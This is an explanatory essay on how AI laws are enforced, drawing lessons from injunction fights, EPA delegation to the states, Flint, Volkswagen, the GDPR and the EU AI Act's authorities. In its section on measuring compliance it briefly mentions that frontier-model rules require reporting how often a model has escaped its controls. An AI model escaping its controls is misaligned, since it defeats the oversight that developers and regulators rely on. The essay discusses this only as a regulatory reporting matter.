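California's AB 2013 requires generative AI developers to publish a summary of the data they trained their systems on. xAI sued in December 2025, just before the law took effect on January 1, and a district court denied its request for an injunction. xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The state has urged that court to uphold the denial, arguing that the law gives the public transparency, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*.

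xAI challenged all three laws with overlapping free-speech arguments, but the only one paused was Colorado's, which the state itself had doubts about. Minnesota and California opposed xAI's motions and kept their laws in force, while Colorado agreed to a pause before xAI had filed a motion for the state to oppose. Three cases cannot prove a pattern, especially when the laws differ so much in content, but they do suggest asking whether the official who must defend a challenged law wants to defend it.

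### What a judge weighs before suspending a law

A preliminary injunction suspends a law until the court has decided the case. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), the Supreme Court required anyone seeking one to show that they are likely to win and likely to suffer irreparable harm without it, that the balance of hardships favors them, and that the order would serve the public interest. Courts apply much the same test to temporary restraining orders, which usually last no more than a few weeks.

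Harm is irreparable if a later judgment could not make up for it. Courts often refuse to count ordinary compliance costs as irreparable harm, but they do count the loss of free speech, even for a short time. This helps explain why AI companies rely so heavily on the First Amendment. A judge who thinks the speech claim is likely to succeed will usually find irreparable harm too. The Minnesota judge took the requirements in a different order, beginning with xAI's delay, and never reached the speech claim, so studying First Amendment law would not have helped anyone predict his decision.

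Courts also weigh the requirements differently. In the Ninth Circuit, a challenger can succeed by raising "serious questions" about a law's validity if the hardships tip sharply in its favor. The Eighth Circuit, which covers Minnesota, demands more from anyone trying to block a statute passed by a state legislature. A company could therefore succeed in the Ninth Circuit with an argument that would fail in the Eighth.

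An injunction may do little for anyone except the plaintiffs who win it. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court ruled that federal judges generally may not grant injunctions broader than the plaintiffs need. If xAI had won in Minnesota, the ban would probably still have applied to every other company with an image generator. Colorado's pause went further than an injunction might have, because the state agreed to it.

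If a judge blocks a law, a company ignores it for a year, and an appeals court then reverses the judge, it is still unclear whether the state can penalize the company for that year's breaches. In *Edgar v. MITE Corp.* (1982), Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that an injunction could not grant permanent immunity, Justice Thurgood Marshall disagreed, and the Court decided the case on other grounds. A cautious company might therefore keep complying with a law that a judge has blocked.

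### California's car standards since 2013

AI laws are too new to show how a dispute plays out over a decade, but vehicle emissions rules offer an example. California needs a federal waiver to set its own car standards, and its right to set them has depended on who holds power in Washington. In January 2013 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) granted a waiver that covered greenhouse gas limits and a quota of zero-emission cars through the 2025 model year. In September 2019, under President Trump, the agency withdrew those parts of the waiver. California and other states sued, but the court put the case on hold after President Biden took office, and the agency restored the waiver in March 2022. California could not enforce the standards for those two and a half years, and no court ruled on whether the withdrawal was lawful.

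In December 2024 the EPA granted a new waiver, for rules that would end sales of new gasoline-only cars by 2035. Congress revoked it, along with waivers for trucks, and Trump signed the resolutions on June 12, 2025. Congress used the Congressional Review Act, which lets it cancel recent agency rules by simple majority, although the Government Accountability Office had concluded that a waiver is not a rule. California and ten other states sued the same day. Their suit will be hard to win because the act limits judicial review. The act also bars the agency from reissuing a rule that is substantially the same.

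Carmakers design cars years before selling them, so they could not wait for the dispute to end. Ford, Honda, Volkswagen, BMW and Volvo signed agreements with California to meet emission targets nationwide whatever happened to the waiver, accepting a cost to get a rule they could plan around. General Motors, Toyota and Fiat Chrysler backed the federal government in court.

Private contracts gave companies and the state some certainty, but only until one side had a reason to leave. Truck makers signed a similar deal in 2023, promising to follow California's standards even if the state lost the authority to impose them. Four of them sued to escape it in August 2025, after Congress had revoked the waivers. The Justice Department joined them, as it later joined xAI, and that October a federal judge temporarily barred California from enforcing the agreement.

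### Ten weeks of the vaccine-or-test rule

A dispute over an emergency rule can begin and end within weeks. On November 5, 2021, the federal workplace-safety agency, OSHA, ordered companies with 100 or more employees to have their workers vaccinated against COVID-19 or tested weekly. The rule covered about 84 million workers and overrode state laws that banned such requirements. More than two dozen states and many businesses challenged it.

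The Fifth Circuit appeals court suspended the rule the next day. Because challengers had sued in courts across the country, federal law required a lottery to assign all the cases to one court, and the Sixth Circuit was chosen. That court reinstated the rule on December 17. OSHA then told employers that, if they were making a good-faith effort to comply, it would not cite them for violating the testing requirements before February 9 or the rest of the rule before January 10. On January 13, 2022, the Supreme Court blocked the rule by six votes to three, 69 days after OSHA published it.

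The Court had ruled only on whether to suspend the rule while the cases went on. It judged that the challengers were likely to win because OSHA's power covers workplace dangers, not public health in general. It declined to weigh the lives the rule might save against its costs. The ruling led OSHA to withdraw the rule less than two weeks later.

A company that had tried to follow the law would have changed its plans three times. In early January, Starbucks told its American workers to get vaccinated or be tested weekly, then dropped the requirement within a week of the Supreme Court's decision. The legal dispute had little effect on some employers, such as the clothing maker Carhartt, that kept their own mandates.

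### How companies respond to unsettled rules

These stories cannot show what the same companies would have done under settled law. Economists have tried to isolate the effect of uncertainty by comparing firms more and less exposed to it. One of the clearest opportunities to do this came from the Clean Air Interstate Rule of 2005, which limited sulfur dioxide and nitrogen oxides from power plants, mostly in the eastern states. To comply, a plant might install a scrubber, which removes sulfur from exhaust and can cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

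After North Carolina sued, a federal appeals court struck down the EPA's entire Clean Air Interstate Rule in July 2008, then revived it in December until the EPA could write a better one. A court suspended the replacement in December 2011, two days before it was due to start, and struck it down in 2012. The Supreme Court revived it in 2014, and it took effect in 2015.

In *Waiting for the Courts* (2019), the economist Jackson Dorsey used the 2008 ruling as a natural experiment, because it was outside the companies' control and left some plants less sure of their obligations than others. He found that the uncertainty led plants to hold back on investment in pollution controls. Comparing plants helped separate the effect of the ruling from that of the deep recession that soon followed, when utilities everywhere were cutting back.

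Companies may respond less to a law in a state that has repealed laws before. Many states require utilities to get a minimum share of their electricity from renewable sources, and a wind farm built to meet such a quota may pay off only if the quota lasts for many years. Kira Fabrizio's *The Effect of Regulatory Uncertainty on Investment* (2013) found that these quotas increased renewable investment less in states that had passed and then repealed laws opening their electricity markets to competition. States that repeal laws may differ in other ways that discourage investors, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction. If the finding carries over to AI, Colorado's repeal may make companies slower to prepare for the state's next AI law, even if nobody challenges it.

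Brandon Julio and Youngsuk Yook found in *Political Uncertainty and Corporate Investment Cycles* (2012) that, across 48 countries, companies invested on average 4.8% less in years with a national election than in other years. This modest drop gives a sense of how much political uncertainty affects investment, but elections create doubt about every policy at once, while a lawsuit over one statute may greatly affect the companies it covers and no others.

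Nobody seems to have made a comparable measurement for AI companies. The available evidence is mostly testimony from groups with an interest in the answer. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, asked Colorado on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce to start the rules' obligations no earlier than twelve months after publishing the final version. Weiser's office had offered only to focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations". Crenshaw objected that this does not bind future enforcement decisions and gives businesses nothing concrete to plan against. He has a point, but a business lobby would probably want the extra year anyway, and his letter contains no evidence of companies putting off work. EPIC and two other advocacy groups asked for stronger rules in the same comment period.

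AI compliance also differs from a scrubber in ways that could make the effect smaller. Much of it is paperwork and staff time, which a company can scale up or down, and some of the records will be useful under other laws. Rebuilding a hiring tool to explain each rejection is more like installing a scrubber, because the company can't get the money back if the law no longer applies.

### When waiting is cheaper

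Companies hold back from complying with a disputed law because waiting can cost less. Suppose compliance costs $4 million if a company starts now, whatever the courts decide. A company that waits for the final ruling pays nothing if the law is struck down and $6 million if it survives, because it then has to rush. Waiting is cheaper on average when the law's chance of surviving is below two thirds, since two thirds of $6 million is $4 million.

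The company may also face penalties for breaches during the wait. Let *F* be the amount, in millions, that it expects to pay for them if the law survives. The average cost of waiting then rises to *p*(6 + *F*), and the break-even chance falls to 4/(6 + *F*).

| Expected penalty if the law survives | Waiting is cheaper when the law's chance of surviving is below |
|---|---|
| None | 67% |
| $0.12 million | 65% |
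| $2 million | 50% |
| $6 million | 33% |

The second row multiplies California's maximum fine of $1 million for one breach by a frontier developer by the illustrative 0.12 chance that a breach of a valid rule ends in a penalty that stands. The expected fine of $120,000 hardly affects the decision. The third row could describe a lender under Colorado's new law. The state's consumer-protection statute allows up to $20,000 per violation and counts each affected consumer separately, so failing to give 500 rejected applicants an explanation could cost $10 million. With a one-in-five chance of paying that, the expected penalty is $2 million, which makes the law worth obeying if it is more likely than not to survive.

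Colorado has given up penalties against all companies for the period of its pause. After the pause, the new law's cure provision could keep the expected penalty low, because the attorney general must give a company 60 days to fix a breach he thinks can be fixed before he takes action. However, he can skip the 60 days if the company broke the law knowingly, and a company that had calculated the expected penalty and decided to wait for his notice before complying would find it hard to deny that it knew.

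Colorado replaced its act with a narrower one, and the chance of such a replacement makes waiting even more attractive. Suppose a company in early 2026 gave the original act a 30% chance of surviving intact, a 50% chance of being replaced by a version that would cost only $1 million to meet, and a 20% chance of disappearing. With no penalties, waiting would cost an average of 0.3 × $6 million + 0.5 × $1 million = $2.3 million, against $4 million for starting at once. Waiting would be much cheaper even though the chance of some form of law was 80%, well above the two-thirds threshold. A company that had built the full risk-management program by May would have spent much of the $4 million on duties the state then abolished.

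Near the break-even point, a small change in a law's chance of surviving can cause a large change in compliance. If many companies face costs like these, with no penalty, nearly all of them will comply early with a law that has a 70% chance of surviving, but almost none will if the chance is 60%. The drop would be less sharp in practice because companies' costs and guesses vary. Even so, the federal government can change what companies do without winning anything in court, if joining a lawsuit persuades enough of their lawyers that a law's chances have fallen from 70% to 60%.

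## When one level of government makes the rules and another enforces them

A law that survives court challenges still needs someone to enforce it. Under delegated enforcement, the enforcer is an agency that did not write the law, may not agree with it and pays much of the cost of applying it. The European Union's AI Act works this way for most AI systems. American pollution law has worked this way since the 1970s, long enough for auditors and economists to measure the results.

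### How states run federal pollution law

Under the Clean Water Act of 1972, a factory or sewage plant that discharges into a river needs a permit limiting how much of each pollutant it may release. EPA sets the national standards behind those limits. A state that wants to handle the permits sends EPA a description of its program, and the state's attorney general certifies that officials have the legal powers they need. If EPA approves, the state writes the permits, inspects the sites and penalizes violators. EPA does this work in the few states without an approved program. By 1995 states were carrying out 81% of inspections and 77% of administrative actions (orders and fines that need no court), according to *Transboundary spillovers and decentralization of environmental policies* (Sigman, 2005).

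Under the Clean Air Act, each state writes a plan for meeting EPA's air-quality standards. If a plan is inadequate, EPA can make new factories in the state offset their emissions two to one, withhold highway money and eventually impose a plan of its own.

EPA also gives the states grants, which cover roughly a quarter of their environmental agencies' budgets, and reviews their enforcement every few years. It can object to a draft permit, and it can inspect or sue a polluter even in a state that runs its own program. In Ohio, according to the law firm Mitchell Williams, EPA's regional office has reviewed the permits of large livestock farms, done its own inspections and taken its own action against violators.

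As a last resort, EPA can take a program back from a state. It must first hold a hearing and give the state time to fix the problems, and afterwards it must issue and enforce every permit with its own staff. Sigman reports that Arkansas refused to impose federal discharge limits and monitoring on municipal sewage plants because it considered them too strict. EPA's regional office said its only recourse was to take back the program, which it called "an unrealistic option". Environmental groups have repeatedly petitioned EPA to withdraw state water programs, but it has never withdrawn a whole one.

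EPA has stepped in over narrower matters. When Texas refused to cover greenhouse gases in its air permits, EPA issued greenhouse gas permits there itself from 2011 until the state took over in 2014. Companies usually prefer a state regulator to a federal one, so governors have some reason to avoid a takeover. But state officials know that EPA doesn't have the staff or money for a full one.

### Uneven inspections and a weaker federal backstop

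Pollution permits differ widely from state to state. In 1996 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, compared permits for facilities of similar size. The pollution they allowed varied more than tenfold, according to Sigman and Traub.

EPA's inspector general has criticized the agency's supervision of the states for years. *EPA Should Revise Outdated or Inconsistent EPA-State Clean Water Act Memoranda* (2010) concluded that the agreements dividing work between EPA and the states did not ensure effective oversight. *EPA must improve oversight of state enforcement* (EPA Office of Inspector General, 2011) found that state programs frequently missed national goals and that EPA did not consistently hold them to account. People interviewed about Louisiana for the 2011 report blamed a lack of resources, natural disasters and a culture that expected the state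 agency to protect industry.

More recent figures exist for hazardous waste, which EPA and the states also police together. E&E News' *Watchdog* reports that inspectors visited 5,499 (81%) of the 6,827 largest producers of such waste between 2020 and 2024, and found violations at 4,661 (about 85%) of those sites. If the other 1,328 sites were similar, more than 1,100 of them also had undetected violations. The true number may be lower, because inspectors probably visit the most suspicious sites first. Penalties also depended on who inspected, with EPA's averaging thousands of dollars more than the states'.

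A company in a state with a weak agency still faces the risk of an EPA lawsuit, but that risk has fallen sharply. The Justice Department filed 16 civil suits against polluters on EPA's behalf in the year after President Trump's second inauguration, according to the Environmental Integrity Project's *Environmental Enforcement Plummets in the First Year of Trump’s Second Term*. The comparable figures were 67 in 2021, President Biden's first year, and 86 in 2017, the first year of Trump's first term, according to Reilly (2026) in *Watchdog*.

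EPA disputes that enforcement has weakened, citing roughly 2,300 civil cases it closed in fiscal year 2025. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Despite What This EPA Says, Enforcement under Trump Has Dropped* counters that the fiscal year began 112 days before Trump's first full day in office and that many of the cases dated from the Biden administration. EPA's count could be accurate even if enforcement has dropped, since an agency can close many old cases while starting few new ones. New cases matter more to a company deciding now whether to fix a leak.

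The states are poorly placed to make up the difference. In 2019 the Environmental Integrity Project, an advocacy group, reported that 30 states had cut spending on pollution control over the previous decade and 40 had cut staff. Congress did not relax the pollution statutes in those years, so reading the law alone would not have shown a company most of the change in its chances of facing a penalty.

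### What happened to the rivers

Audits count inspections and fines, but they provide little evidence of whether the water is dirtier as a result. A state that is strict with a factory near its downstream border pays for the inspections and may lose jobs, while the next state gets most of the cleaner water. Sigman, an economist at Rutgers University, tested whether states with their own programs take advantage of this.

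She used pollution readings from 501 river stations between 1973 and 1995, when many states took over their permit programs. She combined five common pollutants, including phosphorus and the bacteria found in sewage, into a single index of water quality. By comparing each station with itself over time, she removed the effect of lasting differences between rivers. She then tested whether the water got worse after the state upstream took over its program, allowing for changes in income, land use, river flow and other factors.

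Water quality was 4% lower at stations downstream of a state that ran its own program. It was 6% lower where a river formed the border between two states, but that result was less reliable. The average water quality index in the sample was about 60, good enough for fishing but slightly too low for swimming, so a 4% drop is between two and three points. Sigman used earlier estimates of what people would pay for cleaner rivers to put the cost downstream at $17 million in 1983, a small sum for a whole country.

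The study's design is stronger than a simple comparison of states with and without their own programs. The policy changed in one state and the pollution was measured in another, so conditions at the station were unlikely to have caused both. Federal staff took nearly all the samples, which left the states little chance to make their results look better. But the study can't show whether upstream states wrote looser permits, inspected less or went easier on violators, and most of the data are more than forty years old. It supports the modest conclusion that an enforcer gives less weight to harm outside its borders, even when the law it applies is national.

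### Flint

Under the federal Safe Drinking Water Act, EPA sets limits for drinking water and approved states enforce them. In Michigan, the Department of Environmental Quality (DEQ) was responsible for enforcing them. The lead poisoning in Flint shows how two agencies can both have power over a hazard and both fail to act on it.

In April 2014, Flint, then run by an emergency manager the governor had appointed, stopped buying treated water from Detroit and began taking its own from the Flint River. Detroit's water contained a chemical that coats the inside of pipes and keeps lead from dissolving. Flint's plant didn't add such a chemical, and DEQ, the state environmental agency, had advised that the city could monitor the water for a year before deciding whether it needed one. By October, General Motors had stopped using the water at its engine plant because it corroded the parts.

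In February 2015 a test of the tap water at the home of LeeAnne Walters, a Flint resident, found 104 parts of lead per billion. Federal rules call for action when more than a tenth of a city's samples exceed 15. Walters contacted EPA's regional office, which asked DEQ about the city's water treatment. DEQ replied that Flint had a corrosion-control program, but admitted in April that it did not.

Staff at both agencies knew about the high lead levels and the missing treatment by June 24, when EPA employee Miguel Del Toral described them in a memo. DEQ said the rules allowed it to finish monitoring before requiring treatment. EPA's regional managers disagreed, but they kept pressing DEQ in private and asked headquarters for a legal opinion. After the memo leaked, the regional administrator told Flint's mayor that it was only a draft, and a DEQ spokesman said that anyone worried about lead in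 the water could relax. DEQ also had the city drop two high readings from its official test results, which brought the results under the federal threshold.

People outside both agencies forced officials to act. Researchers at Virginia Tech tested water from hundreds of homes, and in September the pediatrician Mona Hanna-Attisha showed that the share of Flint's young children with high levels of lead in their blood had roughly doubled since the switch. The city went back to Detroit's water in October. EPA issued an emergency order on January 21, 2016, almost seven months after Del Toral's memo.

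EPA's inspector general concluded later that year that the regional office had had enough authority and information to issue the order in June 2015. The law allows EPA to act when state and local authorities have not protected the public, but the region's managers had thought that DEQ's activity, though inadequate, barred them from acting. DEQ treated its own reading of the rule as final unless EPA formally overruled it. Delegation gave each agency a reason to wait for the other. A task force appointed by the governor put most of the blame on DEQ, which was fair because DEQ was the enforcer and had given EPA false information.

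### Who enforces the EU's AI Act

The European Commission's AI Office enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, while national authorities supervise most AI systems, meaning finished products such as a tool that ranks job applicants. However, the AI Office can supervise a system when the same company makes both the system and the model it is built on. Marcelin (2026), in *Enforcement of the AI Act*, a briefing for the European Parliament, notes researchers' concern that national authorities still have the dominant role, which could lead to uneven enforcement.

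Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models itself, restrict their access to the market and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). For a company with €10 billion in turnover, 3% is €300 million, far above the few million dollars that American state laws allow. But the unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff when these powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

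The national side has been slow to start. Each member state had until August 2, 2025, to name at least two kinds of authority. A market surveillance authority checks systems already on sale and can impose fines. A notifying authority approves the independent bodies that assess some high-risk systems before sale. In a table last updated on June 17, 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that tracks the law, counted:

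| Status in June 2026 | Member states |
|---|---|
| Both authorities named (9) | Cyprus, Denmark, Finland, Hungary, Ireland, Italy, Lithuania, Malta, Slovenia |
| One named, or a proposal pending (12) | Czech Republic, France, Germany, Latvia, Luxembourg, Netherlands, Poland, Portugal, Romania, Slovakia, Spain, Sweden |
| Neither named (6) | Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia, Greece |

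Germany has since passed its law. Denmark may not belong in the first row. The Danish newspaper B.T. reported on August 6, in *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026), that the country had not yet named a national supervisor, although a 2025 Danish law had designated three authorities. That law may not have covered the transparency rules that had just taken effect, such as the duty to tell people when they are talking to a chatbot. Someone in Denmark with a complaint about a chatbot would have had trouble finding out where to send it.

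The act requires member states to give the authorities they name adequate money and staff, but does not say how much of either. Spain's agency, created in 2023, has about 55 employees, and Germany planned 43 posts for its main authority, according to *Stellungnahme zum Gesetzesentwurf der Bundesregierung zur Durchführung der Verordnung über Künstliche Intelligenz* (Kilian, 2026), written evidence to the German parliament. Kilian's doubts about whether 43 is enough are more telling because he sits on the board of an association of German AI companies.

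About 33 of the German posts are for specialist work. If a thorough review of one AI system took a specialist three months, together they could complete about 130 reviews a year by doing nothing else. They also have many other duties, including advising companies and running a test environment for new products.

The EU and the United States have different powers over a state that is slow to enforce their laws. EPA can take over enforcement from a state, but it cannot order the state to enforce federal law. The European Commission usually cannot do the work of a national authority, though it can sue a member state that fails to name one. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, member states had to name their enforcers by February 2024, but the Commission did not take five of them to court until May 2025.

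### What the EU postponed

Most of the national authorities' hardest work was due to begin on August 2, 2026, when the EU's rules for high-risk AI systems were to take effect. In May 2026 the EU adopted the "digital omnibus" on AI, a set of amendments that postponed those rules. The rules for systems used in areas such as hiring, education and policing now apply from December 2, 2027. For AI built into products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, the date moved from August 2027 to August 2028.

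The European Parliamentary Research Service's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) gives two main justifications for the omnibus. Governments were struggling to set up national authorities, and the technical standards were missing. A company that follows an official standard is presumed to comply with the act, so companies wanted the standards before the duties began. The European standards bodies missed their April 2025 deadline and then an extension to August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still working on the rest.

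Member states' delays in setting up enforcement therefore helped to change the law. The EU would have had one less reason to delay if every member state had named and staffed its authorities by August 2025. Companies that spent money to be ready by August 2026 were in the same position as those that prepared early for Colorado's first AI act, except that the European duties are still due to take effect.

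The omnibus left some rules in force. The bans on certain uses, such as social scoring, have applied since February 2025, and most of the transparency duties since August 2026.

### How Germany divides the job

Germany has a second layer of delegation, because its sixteen states, the *Länder*, normally carry out national laws. While the federal government was drafting its AI law, Hamburg argued that market surveillance is in principle a matter for the Länder, and objected to federal supervision of AI used by Länder authorities in fields such as education. The Bundesrat (2026), the chamber that represents the Länder, complained that the draft gave product-safety authorities more tasks than the AI Act required.

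The Länder, Germany's states, got part of what they wanted. The law appeared in the Bundesgesetzblatt as the *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) and took effect on July 29, according to Schäfer's *Bundesnetzagentur*. It makes the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal regulator of telecoms and energy networks, responsible for every AI system that the law does not assign to another authority. BaFin, the financial regulator, supervises AI in banking and insurance. Product regulators supervise AI in the products they already oversee. The Länder supervise AI used by their own public bodies, and AI that media companies use for journalism or advertising.

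If a company sells essay-grading software to a private school, the Bundesnetzagentur is in charge, but if state schools in all sixteen Länder buy it, up to sixteen other authorities are. The Bundesnetzagentur houses a center that is supposed to encourage them to interpret the act consistently, and the center may set up a joint federal-state committee. Kilian had warned that the center's guidance would not bind the Länder. He proposed requiring any authority that departed from the common interpretation to explain why in writing, but the law's section on coordination includes no such duty.

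Under one clause, the Bundesnetzagentur needs the finance ministry's agreement to use its enforcement powers against a federal tax office that it believes is breaking the AI Act. If the two have not agreed by the deadline that the regulator sets, the case passes to the ministry, which is responsible for the tax offices.

### The country that leads the case

Data protection is the closest precedent for national authorities applying one EU law to large technology companies. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, the authority in the country where a company has its main EU base leads the company's cross-border cases. It investigates and sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned, which have four weeks to object. If the lead authority rejects their objections, a board of all the national authorities settles the dispute by vote. Google, Meta, Apple,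 Microsoft and TikTok all have their main EU base in Ireland, so the Irish Data Protection Commission leads most of the biggest cases.

The rule gives a company one regulator to deal with, but it also makes every European complainant depend on that regulator's pace. Ireland opened an inquiry into WhatsApp's privacy notices in December 2018 and reached a final decision in September 2021. It had proposed a fine of €30 million to €50 million, but the final fine was €225 million after other authorities objected. In a case about Meta's transfers of data to the United States, Ireland proposed no fine. The board insisted on one, and Ireland fined Meta €1.2 billion in May 2023, nearly three years after the inquiry began. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, calculated in 2021 that 98% of the major cross-border cases referred to Ireland were unresolved.

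Critics suspect that Ireland is reluctant to punish these companies because it earns so much from them. The Irish authority has blamed the delays on the complexity of the cases and the need for decisions that survive appeal. Both explanations are plausible, but the gap between the proposed and final fines is stronger evidence for the critics' view than the delays are. From April 2027, new EU rules will set deadlines for these investigations.

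In March 2023 OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had no main base in the EU, so under this rule any national authority could act. Italy's authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there. It restored the service four weeks later with clearer privacy notices, an age check and a way to object to the use of personal data in training. In February 2024 OpenAI began serving Europeans from an Irish company, which made Ireland's authority the lead regulator.

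The AI Act does not give any one country the lead in overseeing an AI system. A national authority that finds an unlawful system can restrict it in its own market if the company does not correct the problem, and must then notify the Commission and the other member states. If none of them objects within three months, every member state has to take similar steps; otherwise the Commission decides.

| Law | Who enforces | What others can do if the enforcer is slow |
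|---|---|---|
| Clean Water Act | The state, once EPA has approved its program | EPA can sue the polluter or, in theory, take back the program |
| GDPR, cross-border cases | The country of the company's main EU base | Other authorities can impose urgent measures for up to three months, or object once there is a draft decision |
| AI Act, most AI systems | Any country where the system is on sale | Another country's authority can act, and its restriction spreads if nobody objects |
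| AI Act, general-purpose models | The Commission | National authorities can ask the Commission to act |

A slow authority in one country therefore cannot delay action against an AI system in all the others, and a company gains less by basing itself in a lenient country. The procedure still needs at least one authority with enough staff to start a case. For general-purpose models, the act keeps the GDPR's weakness of relying on a single enforcer that nobody can replace. That enforcer is the Commission, however, which does not depend on any one company for jobs and taxes as a small country might.

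### Measuring a river and reading a file

Regulators and outsiders can measure pollution without the polluter's help. Instruments in the smokestacks of large power plants record emissions every hour, and an inspector can take a sample where a factory's pipe meets the river. Companies supply much of the routine data, since holders of water permits test their own discharges and send in the results. But lying in those reports is a crime, and outsiders can check them. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to pass laboratory tests, and was caught after researchers in West Virginia measured the exhaust on the road. In Flint, after officials discarded two readings, residents could still mail bottles of water to Virginia Tech for testing.

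Outsiders can easily check compliance with some AI rules. Anyone can open a chatbot and see whether it discloses that it is a machine. A researcher with access to a hiring tool can submit pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's sex and compare the scores.

The rules for the most capable models are much harder for outsiders to check. They cover how much computing power a company used in training, what its safety tests found and how often a model has escaped its controls. The company has the records and nobody else can easily reconstruct them, whereas a water regulator with its own monitoring stations can collect some of the evidence itself. In November 2026 the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents, including how many there had been and where they had affected the EU, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

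The same gap makes it harder for the Commission to check whether national authorities are doing their job. Sigman could detect lax states because federal staff measured the rivers regardless of how well each state enforced the rules. Nobody takes comparable readings of AI systems across Europe. If one country's authority opens two cases a year and another's opens fifty, the first country may have more compliant companies or a less active authority, and the Commission will struggle to tell which. The problem is probably worse in Europe than in the United States, where auditors had more evidence and still took decades to get EPA to act on their findings, with limited success.

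The Commission's new power to evaluate models directly could give it some measurements of its own. By October, critics were complaining about the pace and resources of its enforcement, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (2026). In a November open letter, three advocacy groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell pointed out that the act's most demanding duties rely on what companies declare about themselves. They asked EU leaders to build the capacity to check those declarations, starting with computing power and test results, and to follow up the Commission's written questions with evaluations and, if necessary, fines.

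## When several governments can enforce against the same company

In Flint, a state agency and a federal agency both had the power to order better water treatment, and for months neither used it. When enforcement powers overlap, one enforcer can make up for another's failure, but each may also leave the work to the other. AI companies now face overlapping enforcement. By mid-October 2026, nine states had sued OpenAI, and 42 attorneys general had joined an investigation of it.

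### How much a backup adds

If several enforcers decide independently, the chance that at least one acts is one minus the product of the chances that each does not:

P = 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₙ)

If one government has a 0.2 chance of acting against a company, adding two more with the same chance more than doubles the company's risk of enforcement, to 1 − 0.8³ = 0.488, assuming they act independently. But if each of the three relaxes because it relies on the others, and its chance of acting falls to 0.05, the risk is 1 − 0.95³, or about 0.14, which is lower than with the single government. The three together pose less risk than the one whenever each one's chance of acting is below about 0.07.

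The volunteer's dilemma, a game the sociologist Andreas Diekmann described in 1985, shows why enforcers might relax that much. Suppose every attorney general's office benefits if any of them sues, but the one that sues spends half of what the benefit is worth. A lone office will always sue. When there are several, an office that sues keeps half the benefit, while one that waits gets all of it if another office sues and nothing otherwise. In equilibrium, each office sues just often enough to make the two choices equally good, which happens when there is an even chance that another office will sue. At least one office then sues 75% of the time if there are two offices, 65% if there are three and 51% if there are 42.

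State attorneys general have more reason to act than the players in Diekmann's game. They can split the cost of a case, and voters elect them in 43 states, so whoever leads a popular lawsuit gets credit that the others don't.

Attorneys general also don't decide independently, because those of the same party tend to take up the same causes. Suppose three share a party that cares about AI in half of all years. Each acts with a chance of 0.4 in those years and never acts in the others. Each still has an average chance of 0.2, but the average chance that at least one acts in a given year is 0.5 × (1 − 0.6³) = 0.392, compared with 0.488 if they decided independently. That chance is 0.78 in years when the party cares about AI and zero in the rest. Two offices from opposing parties whose interest alternated would give a steady chance of 0.4, slightly higher than the average for the three from one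 party.

### Volkswagen in the United States and Europe

Two agencies regulated Volkswagen's rigged diesel cars in the United States because California sets its own emissions standards. After the West Virginia researchers published their road measurements in May 2014, the California Air Resources Board (CARB) and the federal EPA both asked Volkswagen for an explanation. The company blamed technical faults and recalled about 500,000 cars that December to update their software. CARB retested repaired cars, found they still emitted too much nitrogen oxide, and gave EPA the results in July 2015. Both agencies then refused to approve the 2016 models until Volkswagen explained the readings. On September 3 it admitted installing software to cheat emissions tests.

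CARB did much of the testing, and EPA could keep the new cars out of the whole country. Because the agencies shared their evidence, they put more pressure on the company than either could have alone. The formula for independent enforcers leaves out this gain.

About 8.5 million cars with the same software were on the road in the European Union. EU law had banned such devices since 2007 and left enforcement to the member states (28 by 2015), none of which caught Volkswagen. A car approved in one country can be sold in all of them, so each authority could assume that the one that approved the car had checked it. The European Commission's research center had measured excess emissions on the road years earlier, and a European Parliament inquiry concluded in 2017 that member states had failed to enforce the ban. Reliance on one another was probably only part of the reason they failed, since several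 of those governments also had large diesel industries to protect.

### When one enforcer has already settled

Under the federal hazardous-waste law, as with water permits, a state can run its own program in place of EPA's. EPA sometimes sues a polluter over conduct that a state has already dealt with, which lawyers call overfiling. Two federal appeals courts have disagreed about whether the hazardous-waste law allows this.

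Workers at a Harmon Industries plant in Missouri, which made circuit boards for railroad equipment, threw used solvent out of the back door for about 14 years. The company discovered this in 1987 and reported itself to the state, which supervised a cleanup and settled in 1993 without a fine. EPA wanted a fine anyway, and its administrative judge imposed one of $586,716. In *Harmon Industries v. Browner* (1999), the Eighth Circuit rejected the fine. The law gives a state's action under its approved program the same force as EPA's, so the court held that EPA could seek its own penalty only if the state had taken no action or had lost approval for its program.

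In *United States v. Power Engineering* (2002), a Denver metal-finishing company had contaminated groundwater with chromium. Colorado had ordered a cleanup and fined the company, but had not made it set money aside to guarantee the work. EPA sued to get that guarantee, and the Tenth Circuit allowed the suit.

The boundary between the two circuits runs through the Kansas City area, so a factory on the Missouri side can treat a settlement with the state as final, while a factory in Kansas cannot. The split may not last, because the Tenth Circuit had found the statute ambiguous and deferred to EPA's reading, and in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024) the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring in that way. Judges elsewhere who took up the question now would have to interpret the statute themselves.

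*Harmon* lets a lenient state protect a company from a stricter federal agency, while *Power Engineering* gives a company less reason to admit violations to its state, since the federal agency may still bring its own case. Frontier developers will have a similar worry about reporting incidents, because a settlement with California's attorney general would not bind New York's.

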